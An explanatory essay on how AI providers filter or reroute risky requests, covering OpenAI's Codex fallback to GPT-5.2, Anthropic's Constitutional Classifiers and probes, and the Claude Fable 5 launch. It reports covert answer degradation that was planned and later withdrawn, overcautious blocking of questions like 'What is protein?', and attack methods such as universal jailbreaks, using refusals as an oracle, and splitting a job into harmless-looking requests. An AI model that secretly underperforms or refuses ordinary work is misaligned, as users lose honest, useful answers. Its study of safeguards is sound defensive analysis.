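# Routing versus filtering of AI requests

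## What filters and routers do with a request

Companies that run AI systems usually screen what users send before or while a model answers. Software estimates how risky a request is, and a filter or router then acts on the estimate. A filter allows or denies the request. A router sends it to one of several destinations, such as a less capable model, a model that reasons for longer, or a person. Both can use the same risk estimate, and OpenAI has used both for a single model. They differ in what happens to people whose requests look dangerous, many of whom have done nothing wrong.

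### From the request to the log

Suppose a developer pastes a file into an AI coding tool and types "find vulnerabilities in this code". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives almost the same sentence as an example of a prompt with unclear intent. The answer could help the code's owner patch it or help an intruder break in. A request whose answer can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes is a dual-use request.

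A request is everything sent to the AI system for one answer. The newly typed message is only a small part of it. The rest can include the earlier conversation, attached files, search results, and the application developer's standing instructions to the model (the system message). In *SEAR*, Zhang, Zheng and Xu (2026) built an evaluation system for AI gateways, the single entry points through which companies send traffic to several providers' models. They found that the task and its background are often mixed together across several turns of a conversation, so software has to separate them before it can label either. In the case of the developer seeking help, an earlier message might mention a contract to test the code, or a server that the developer got into last night.

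Some systems also use information from outside the conversation. In a help article on extra safety checks for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI lists three triggers: the content of the request, the content of the response, and a high volume of recent requests that looked risky from the same account. The third trigger can send every request from the account through the checks for a while, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology.

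All this material goes to a detector, which judges how risky a request or a partial answer is. The detector is either a rule or a classifier, a program trained to sort inputs into categories. Detectors vary in speed and accuracy. *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) compared several on one benchmark. A small, old-fashioned text classifier reached 88% accuracy in under 4 milliseconds. Large language models did best, at 91%, but took 62 milliseconds when run locally and 669 milliseconds when called over the internet. The delay matters if every user has to wait for the verdict. The benchmark mixed questions about law, finance and health with hate speech, foreign-language text and off-topic questions, so the figures measure how well these programs sort topics. They are much weaker evidence of how well the programs would stop an attacker who rewrites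 a request until it passes.

The system intervenes when a risk score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. This can happen after the answer has started. For example, some of OpenAI's customers can receive an error partway through a response.

As a last step, the gateway that Zhang and colleagues describe logs the user, model, provider, region, response time and any error for every request. A second model labels what the user wanted, whether the answering model refused and how safe the answer was, but for only a sample of requests, because judging all of them would cost too much.

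### Filter and router defined

Šléher and colleagues formally define "guarded query routing", in which a system must assign each incoming query to one of *k* subject areas or conclude that it belongs to none. One of their classifiers computes a probability for each area and classifies the query as "none" if no probability reaches the threshold. Each area has a destination, which could be a specialised model, a more powerful model, a rule-based program or a human chat partner.

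The definition also applies to risk if pipelines replace subject areas. A pipeline is the full process that produces an answer: the model, its instructions, its tools and any human check. A router then uses the detector's result to pick one of *k* pipelines, or none. A filter is formally a router with *k* equal to one, because it can only send a request to the requested pipeline or to none.

Conversely, an operator can turn a working filter into a router by sending flagged requests to another model instead of returning an error message, without changing the detector. Such a router can only choose between two pipelines, because the filter gives a yes-or-no label. Šléher and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta that labels text as compliant or not, and noted that it cannot act as a router in their setting, which requires a choice between law, finance and health.

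The remaining difference is practical. When a filter flags a request, the user receives an error or a fixed message instead of an answer. A router sends the request to another pipeline, and the user receives whatever that pipeline produces, which may look just like the answer they expected. A refusal, meaning a response that declines the request, can come from a model as well as a filter, so the model at the new destination may still refuse.

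### One prompt through both

A filter or a router could have acted on the developer's prompt in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, which require extra safeguards at that level.

Suppose the detector gives the prompt a risk score of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6 (both numbers are invented). According to *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI documentation page for the launch, classifiers in Codex, the company's coding tool, rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cybersecurity skills. GPT-5.2 was the fallback model, which answers when the requested model is not allowed to. The developer would still get a code review, though perhaps one that misses subtler bugs. Request logs and a notice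 in the command-line version of Codex named the responding model, and notices elsewhere were to follow. The rerouting could continue after this prompt because OpenAI was then mostly checking accounts and planned to check single requests later.

Developers who called the model through the API, the interface for other companies' software, faced something closer to a filter. A poster in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted OpenAI's notice that developers could temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passed set thresholds, with the error code "cyber_policy" in place of an answer. OpenAI has kept this design for later models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, explains that if a customer attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can cut off one user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI may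 cut off the whole organisation. It also blocks individual requests from customers whose data it does not retain.

If the developer owns the code, the detector has flagged a harmless request, which is a false positive. The filter gives the developer no review, and the router gives them a weaker one. If an intruder pastes stolen code, describes it as their own and scores 0.5, the detector has missed a harmful request, which is a false negative. The two designs do equally badly here because both send the request to the full model. A lower threshold would catch the intruder but also flag more owners. When the detector does catch an intruder, the filter gives them nothing, while the router gives them whatever GPT-5.2 is willing and able to find. How much harm each design does overall depends on how rare intruders are.

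When a detector stops working, a filter can fail closed and block all requests, so the developer's prompt would get an error, or fail open and let them all through, so the prompt would reach GPT-5.3-Codex unchecked. With a router, the operator can also send all traffic to the fallback model until the detector recovers. Everyone would get worse coding help during that time but could keep working.

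### Where a router can send a request

A router can also send a request to a more careful model rather than a less capable one. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had picked. Alternatively, the operator can keep the same model and give it stricter instructions. The parental controls in the same announcement do roughly this, applying age-appropriate rules for the model's behaviour by default to a teenager's linked account. These rules apply because of who the user is, regardless of how the message is worded.

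An organisation can also use routing to keep private data on a locally hosted model, one that it runs on its own machines. A hospital might have no objection to a doctor's question about a patient but still not want the patient's file to reach an outside company. Its gateway could send questions containing patient data to the local model and everything else to a stronger commercial one. The detector would then look for personal data rather than dangerous knowledge.

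The remaining destinations involve people. In an approval queue, the system prepares an action and waits for someone to approve it. OpenAI recommends this in *Cybersecurity checks* to developers whose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) can take sensitive security actions. The developer's software should deny unauthorised actions, pause ambiguous or high-risk ones for human approval, block those actions if no review is available, and keep audit logs. The person who approves need not work for the provider. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it may pause a conversation if the agent seems to have misread its instructions, and that the user then decides how to continue. A router can also hand the whole conversation to a person, who writes the answer rather than only approving or rejecting what the system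 has prepared.

Real systems mix these forms. The extra checks for GPT-5.6 work as a slow filter. They hold the answer while an automated review runs, then either release it or display a notice that the content can't be shown. While the user waits, OpenAI may offer a retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and weaker model that does not go through the same checks. OpenAI states that this control never switches models silently. As in the Codex design, a weaker model is available, but the user decides whether to use it.

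All of this is routing for control, which decides by risk. Routing for cost uses the same machinery to send harder questions to more expensive models, and the router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in August 2025 began that way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit intent, such as "think hard about this" in the prompt. OpenAI kept training it on signals such as users switching models by hand, and smaller models took over when a user reached a usage limit. A mistake by such a router wastes money or produces a shallow answer. OpenAI has since withdrawn most of it. In December 2025 it stopped automatic switching for users on the free and low-priced Go plans. Gizmodo, in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*,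 presented this as a saving, because the router had been sending those users' harder questions to more powerful models. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, argued that OpenAI should have taught users that a slower answer is often a better one. OpenAI removed the feature from the Plus and Pro plans on 14 September 2026, though its *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still lists a setting for automatic thinking in Business workspaces. On Plus and Pro, ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety.

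### Finding the rules, judging the request, enforcing the result

*Which Rules Matter Now?* (Nguy, 2026) separates three steps that a single risk score obscures: finding which rules a proposed action touches, judging the action under those rules, with their conditions and exceptions, and enforcing the judgment. XACML, an access control standard whose version 3.0 dates from 2013, already separates the last two. A "policy decision point" evaluates a request and a "policy enforcement point" carries out the result. But XACML starts from a structured request with the relevant facts already filled in, while AI systems receive requests in ordinary sentences, before anyone has worked out which rulebooks apply.

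Nguy's example is an employee who proposes to send two weeks of customer-support transcripts to a new AI vendor for a test. The proposal involves rules on procurement, privacy, information security and the use of AI. It may also involve rules on cross-border transfers, but the employee has not said where the vendor processes data. A rule on how long to keep temporary copies could easily be missed because the proposal doesn't mention copies.

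Nguy proposes finding the rulebooks by closeness in meaning. An encoder turns each passage of a rulebook into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system scales these vectors to the same length, averages them, and scales the average again to get the rulebook's "centroid". It also turns the proposed action into a vector *a*, scaled to the same length, and compares it with each centroid *c* by cosine similarity, *a · c*. Every rulebook whose similarity reaches a declared threshold goes to review, so the system may select several rulebooks or none. Selecting none means that the system has abstained, which never counts as permission, and the institution must have decided beforehand what happens in that case. If the input is malformed, the system fails closed, meaning that it does not let the action proceed.

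Nobody has shown that this works. Nguy proposes seven studies but reports no experiments, and he discloses patent applications on related ideas. He also acknowledges that an average mostly reflects the common language in a rulebook, so it can lose a rare but important exception. However, the distinction between the three acts does not depend on the centroids, and it helps show what a filter or a router can fix.

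If the developer's pasted file belongs to a client, both the AI provider's cybersecurity policy and the client's confidentiality agreement apply. The policy requires someone to judge whether the developer has permission to test the code, while the agreement determines whether the code may be shared outside the company at all. A detector built for cybersecurity misuse gives no information about whether the agreement allows sharing, however low its score. Replacing a filter with a router changes only the enforcement. If the detector classifies the request as an innocent code review, both designs send the client's file to the outside model.

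## The case for refusing: filters that allow or deny

A filter can only allow or refuse a request, so the case for it depends heavily on how often its detector is wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once tested a filter that refused nearly half the traffic on its chat site, a rate too high for a product. A later filter refused about one request in two thousand, which makes plain refusal look much more reasonable, at least for a narrow set of subjects.

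### From word lists to classifiers

The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any message containing a listed term. It is fast and easy to check, but it treats a toxicologist and a poisoner alike if both name the same poison, and it misses a poisoner who describes the substance without naming it. Moderation scores were an improvement. A classifier scores each text in several categories, such as violence or self-harm, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. The United Nations University commentary *From ‘Catching Bad Words’ to ‘Understanding Bad Intent’* presents the newest classifiers as the next step. Its title overstates what they can do, since an honest and a dishonest person can type the same sentence and the classifier's only input is the text.

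Current filters use language models as classifiers, which can run at several points. An input classifier scores the request before the model answers, so its score can't reflect what the answer will actually contain. An output classifier scores the answer. Waiting for the complete answer would delay the response to the user, so many output classifiers score the text as it streams and cut it off once the score passes the threshold.

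According to Anthropic's documentation for the Claude 4 models of 2025, when the API cut off a response in this way, it returned "refusal" as the reason but no message, so developers had to write their own explanation for the user. They also had to remove or rewrite the refused turn, or the conversation would keep producing refusals. They still paid for the tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time) up to the cut-off. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how to avoid half-finished answers in the API by holding back the stream for review, as with GPT-5.6.

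### Turning written rules into a filter

The best-documented filters of this kind come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. The concern was that a non-expert could use one to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a person would need reliable, detailed help with many separate steps, so getting a single answer past the safeguards would not help them much.

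The method starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques to them. The team adds harmless text from contractors and trains the classifiers on all of it. If a new danger appears, the team can edit the list and generate new data. Sharma and colleagues found that the permitted categories were essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

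The output classifier must score an answer before it is finished, but its training labels describe whole answers. It therefore learns to estimate, after each token *t*, the probability *p_t* that the complete answer will be harmful. At the start of training, each estimate counts separately. Sharma and colleagues then gradually shift to the highest estimate so far, using the formula (1 − ω) · *p_t* + ω · max(*p_1*, …, *p_t*), where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The running maximum matches how the classifier is used, because a single score above the threshold ends the answer and later scores cannot restart it.

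Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a first prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But this prototype also refused about 44% of the chat site's traffic. One report looked like a complete success at first, because a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised a flag. The mechanism that blocks the output therefore needs testing as well as the classifier.

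For a second version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds, chosen to catch the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. The success rate of attack types absent from the training data fell from 86% to under 5%. The filter refused an additional 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These figures are for chemical weapons alone. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic, which suggests that a filter's refusals grow quickly with the number of subjects it covers.

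### A cheap check before a costly one

The first-generation classifiers judged the request and the answer separately, and each could look harmless without the other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request as the answer is generated. This more than halved the rate of serious successful attacks but increased the compute the filter needed by 50%.

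To reduce the computing that filtering requires, developers run a lightweight check on all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm there uses some extra computing but doesn't deny anyone an answer. This is a kind of routing, but it happens entirely inside the detector, and the user still gets either the requested model's answer or a refusal.

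The first check in the current design is a linear probe. A language model computes many internal numbers, called activations, for every token it produces. The probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds the results to get a risk score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

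Training the probe on unfinished text is difficult because the labels cover whole conversations. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. The shared opening is labeled harmful in one and harmless in the other, so ordinary training would push its score to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token in proportion to exp(*z_t*/τ), where *z_t* is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. Low-scoring tokens then have almost no effect on training, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with little penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and is therefore penalized heavily. The averaging keeps a single odd word from stopping an answer.

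When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores as 0.55 · *z_probe* + 0.45 · *z_classifier*. With hypothetical scores of 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier, the result is −0.25, which is below a threshold of zero, so the answer continues. The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

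Anthropic ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score real requests but don't act on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second check cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

The table gives results for the four designs Cunningham and colleagues compared. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

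| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the best supported of these results. Anthropic estimates that the current system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

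The ranking by robustness is much less certain, because it is based on very few successful attacks: 13 in 695,000 attempts for the first design, and one in 198,000 for the last. The usual 95% confidence interval for a single event extends to about 5.6 events. For the last design, that would be 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is worse than the first design's 0.019. The designs also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody had found one for the fourth when the paper was published.

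Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 experiment, which used other rules and an older model. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a first-generation design themselves, it refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The 0.036% in the conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* is for the third design. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but in the paper it covers all flagged traffic, including any real attacks, so the share of requests that were harmless and flagged is at most 0.05%.

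### What a blocked customer sees

OpenAI's cybersecurity checks show how allowing and denying works for a company that builds on someone else's model. Suppose the developer who asked for vulnerabilities in a file gets the "cyber_policy" error. For customers whose data OpenAI retains, this error means that OpenAI has suspended access to the model, not just rejected that request, so a request to fix a typo would fail as well.

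The suspension lasts seven days, and a customer who needs access sooner has to contact support. OpenAI says it is still calibrating the system and may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work. Its general API rules can be harsher. If OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has violated its policies, it blocks that user's identifier from all future GPT-5 requests. OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock individual identifiers.

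In OpenAI's apps, a user can mark a refusal as mistaken with a thumbs-down, but this doesn't immediately lift checks on the account. OpenAI asks people whose harmless requests keep failing to send support the exact safety message and the model's name. It also directs security professionals and some biologists to trusted access, a programme that relaxes safeguards for users after checking their identity and purpose.

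Two customers have described their experience of such blocks. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports using Codex to move data between systems that his own team ran. The job went through, but a warning for cyber abuse arrived about a day later, and the reply to his appeal didn't identify the prompt that had caused it. Alvarez (2025), in *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, wrote that Microsoft's Azure, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, had blocked his whole service. Some of his users were medical students who might have uploaded study material with explicit medical terms, and he had expected the API to deny only the offending request. Nobody has independently confirmed either account. Neither man was complaining about a refused request, and a filter that denies single requests would have spared Alvarez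 most of his trouble.

### Who wants a plain refusal

Many of the arguments for refusing openly came up in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. If its classifiers flagged a chat message about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice of the switch. For requests about developing frontier language models, Anthropic had planned to have Fable 5 give worse answers without telling the user. After two days of protest, the company extended the visible fallback to these requests.

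Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, summarised the critics' basic expectation that a tool either does what the user asks or tells them it won't. The blogger mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, came closest to calling for plain refusal, objecting to "silent degradation rather than an honest no", but also accepted a visible fallback as a clear signal. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had no classifier that would openly downgrade AI research requests. Willison (2026) welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting AI research requests altogether. These critics objected mostly to secrecy, so their objections only partly support plain refusal over an open fallback.

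The critics valued refusals most for letting users know that a request had been blocked. As mkotlikov argued, a user who is refused by mistake can see the block and find a way around it. If the answer is secretly weakened instead, the user can't tell whether the problem is hard or the prompt is badly written, and may spend hours looking for the fault in their own data.

Attackers learn from a visible block too. Another blogger, thezvi, compared such blocks to an oracle in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, because an attacker can see from each one which wording fails. The provider then has to widen the filter, which catches more harmless requests. Anthropic gave the same reason for its original plan, but thezvi still preferred visibility. Anthropic had estimated that the hidden measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but far more users would have wondered whether it was affecting them. Thezvi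 thought openly downgrading ten times as many requests would do less damage than that suspicion.

Refusals can also leave users unsure why they were refused. The forum poster knew that OpenAI had objected to something but could not find out what. Users who are refused know they won't get an answer, but they learn the reason only if the provider gives one.

With a filter, the provider also doesn't have to trust a second model with the request. A fallback model receives the requests that a detector has flagged as dangerous, so someone has to test how it handles them. Ordinary safety training may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues measured the 86% attack success rate on a model with safety training but no classifiers. That model is now old, and the attacks were already known to work on a model without safety training, but a fallback model would receive similarly selected requests.

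However, thezvi pointed out that Opus 4.8 stayed on sale under its old conditions. Anyone whom Fable 5 refused could have pasted the same request into Opus 4.8. When the older model is already public, the provider has accepted that risk, and a refusal delays an attacker by only a few seconds. The argument for refusing is much stronger for requests that no model should answer, such as how to synthesise Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

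Filters are also easier to measure than routers. Two numbers, the rates of false positives and false negatives, describe a filter's decisions. Cunningham and colleagues could compare their classifiers fairly by setting each to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations and counting how many attacks succeeded. To compare two routers this way, they would also have had to grade the fallback model's answers for usefulness to honest users and danger in the hands of dishonest ones.

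Even when the average error rate is low, the errors can be concentrated in one field. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry and a filter refused 0.05% of all requests, all of them about chemistry, then 5% of chemistry requests would be refused. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's false positives were more noticeable on chemistry questions. Providers could address this by publishing error rates for each field, which would require only separate test sets. A harder problem, raised by mkotlikov, is that Anthropic wrote the definition, trained the classifier and did the counting behind the 0.03% figure, and outsiders could check none of it. When refusals are visible, customers can at least count the ones they receive.

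The remaining argument for refusing is that it never passes off one model's answer as another's. mkotlikov compared the hidden weakening to a fuel station that charges for premium and pumps regular, since Fable 5 would have cost the same either way. Mixing models also troubled people who test them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Evaluators had to decide whether they were measuring Fable 5 alone or the combination that customers would use. If Fable 5 had refused those tasks instead, its score would have been lower but based only on its own responses.

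A clear label on the answer solves most of this, as long as the label reaches the reader. When OpenAI began rerouting requests in Codex, only the command-line version showed a notice at first. An answer can also lose its label when someone copies it into a report or passes it to another program. A refusal avoids this problem because it produces no answer that could be mislabeled.

### Legitimate work and users who leave

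The most common complaint about filters is that they stop legitimate work, and Fable 5 provided many examples. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist's question, "What is protein?", triggered a downgrade. Osmani got the same response to "What is a cell?", a request for help with nicotine withdrawal, and a statistics calculator for clinical trial data. Goldman reported that even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Opus 4.8 still answered the downgraded requests, which a plain filter would have refused.

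In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions had a fallback. That upper limit is far above the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, even allowing for the difference between sessions and single requests. Much of the gap probably comes from scope. The Sonnet filter covered weapons of mass destruction, while Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity and large parts of biology and chemistry, and Anthropic had set them cautiously. Defenders of refusal can therefore reply that a filter should cover only subjects in which few honest people need the blocked answer. This works for nerve agents but works badly for finding vulnerabilities in code, which is routine work for security teams.

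A refusal also leaves the customer to decide what to do next, which can be useful in software. A company that has tested its product with one model may well prefer an error, which its own program can handle, to an answer from a model it has never tested. Through the API, a flagged Fable 5 request produced a refusal unless the developer had enabled fallback. In its launch announcement, which Interconnects quotes, Anthropic called an answer from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal", and that is hard to dispute for a person chatting about cells.

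Some users may respond to refusals by switching to tools without a provider's filter. Lambert reported that the June dispute had given his peers who build open models a "unanimous motivation and concern". People can run such models on their own machines, where the original developer can neither block nor see their requests. But Lambert gave no figures for how many users had switched, and he was angry about the hidden weakening. He found the visible filters frustrating for users but wrote that Anthropic was "definitely within its power" to impose them. Visible refusals may also drive people away, but the June dispute is weak evidence that they do. If refusals push an attacker or a security researcher to a less capable open model, either one loses the abilities the filter was protecting.

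## The case for answering with a less capable model

A provider can send flagged requests to a less capable fallback model. This makes sense if a request is dangerous only because the newest model can do something that earlier models can't, since an earlier model can then answer it without adding any danger. A user whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality.

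Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) applies this argument to biology. According to Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities they could not find anywhere else. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, which is weaker in biology and can't help such a user as much. With this fallback, Anthropic doesn't have to sort the requests by purpose, which would be very difficult. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a poisoner might ask for help with the same step.

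Strictly, the argument requires the weaker model to add nothing to what an attacker already has, but Anthropic claims only that it adds less. That requirement is most plausibly met when the weaker model is already on sale, as Opus 4.8 was.

Anthropic also concludes that fallback lets a provider release a powerful model before it has a precise detector, because users whose harmless requests are flagged still get an answer. It launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests going to a weaker model, since building a precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Refusing those requests would have allowed an equally early launch, but people asking about their lab results would have got no answer. Anyone who thinks companies release powerful models too early could fairly count the earlier release against the design.

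### GPT-5.3-Codex and the flagged accounts

The first large case was the rerouting from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company was already treating its recent models as "High" capability in biology, but this was the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a third-party guide by Vaughan, quotes part of the definition of "High" in cybersecurity as a model that can "remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

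OpenAI had trained the new model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, so the router handled work that both attackers and defenders do, including analyzing malware, searching for vulnerabilities and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). OpenAI called the approach precautionary and expected it to affect a very small share of traffic.

However, OpenAI mostly rerouted whole accounts rather than single requests. According to Vaughan, repeated flags could send all of a user's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user verified their identity or the restriction ended. The capability argument doesn't justify this. The newer model's hacking skills don't matter when someone asks Codex to rename a button, so sending that request to GPT-5.2 makes nobody safer. OpenAI planned to switch to rerouting single requests, partly because it recognised that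 identity checks would not suit everyone.

Operators do have a reason to look at an account's history, because an attacker can divide a job into many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic cited attacks of this kind when it began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. But an operator could use that history to judge how suspicious the next security request is, and still let the full model handle ordinary requests, such as renaming a button.

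Complaints began within days. In *Ask HN*, a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, a subscriber to the Pro plan wrote that Codex became slower and felt different on the afternoon of 12 February. The subscriber switched on the logs and found that "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" had produced the answer. According to a later note in the thread, the problem returned even though the subscriber had verified their identity. On OpenAI's forum, a poster in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* accused the company of using false cybersecurity flags to take back access that people already had.

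Some of this may have been due to a bug. In another Hacker News thread, started by usefulposter, the commenter connorshinn wrote that a bug had caused OpenAI to wrongly flag users for cyber abuse, and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. This is one commenter's account, not a statement from OpenAI. If it is right, the router limited the bug's effect, because the affected users could keep working, but it also made the bug harder to notice, since a weaker answer attracts less attention than an error message.

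Vaughan reports that by April requests to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were also being rerouted to GPT-5.2. When the requested model improves and the fallback model stays the same, each false positive gives the user a larger drop in capability. Vaughan adds that GPT-5.2 refuses more security questions than the newer models, but he cites no source. If he is right, some honest users were rerouted to GPT-5.2 and then refused anyway.

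The February arrangement no longer works for most Codex users. OpenAI has withdrawn both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, according to the title of the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. For the later GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI documents the slower review with an optional retry on GPT-5.6 Luna. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI estimates that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It offers the retry because it expects these safeguards to get in the way of honest users.

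Under this procedure, an account's recent activity in Codex can still lead OpenAI to apply the extra checks in ChatGPT, and vice versa. The checks are temporary, but new risky activity extends them. Unlike the accounts rerouted in February, an account under these checks keeps the requested model.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic used the capability argument on a larger scale. In April 2026 it had given Claude Mythos Preview, the first of what it calls its Mythos-class models, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. (Vetted organisations got the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.)

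In the launch post, Anthropic describes classifiers for three areas. The cybersecurity classifiers covered writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) and other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving from one machine to the next. The distillation classifiers targeted attempts to collect Fable 5's output to train a competing model. In biology and chemistry, where Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons, it now sent most requests to Opus 4.8. Willison reported from the system card that a fourth set of safeguards, for work on frontier AI models, at first weakened Fable 5's answers without a fallback or a notice.

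Anthropic supported the wider biology rule with one experiment. It asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a kind that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The results had not been published. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without any explicit training for the task. Anthropic argued that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, but noted that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. The experiment is decent evidence for the first half of the capability argument, that the new models can do something the old ones couldn't, but much weaker evidence that this ability is enough for a weapon.

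Anthropic wrote that more than 95% of early sessions had no fallback, and that users in those sessions got effectively the performance of Mythos 5. But the 95% figure is an average over all users. Most biology requests went to Opus 4.8, so a working biologist would have seen a fallback in almost every session.

The claims about resistance to attacks were strong. Bug bounty participants, who were paid for the flaws they found, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Other outside testers had found none that worked on long tasks, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. One partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them.

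Anthropic also reported that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cybersecurity tasks. For that test, it set Fable 5 to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, as the real product does, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The result therefore measures the classifiers, but not how much Opus 4.8's answers would have helped an attacker using the real product.

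### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its other models stayed available, so customers could still choose Opus 4.8 themselves.

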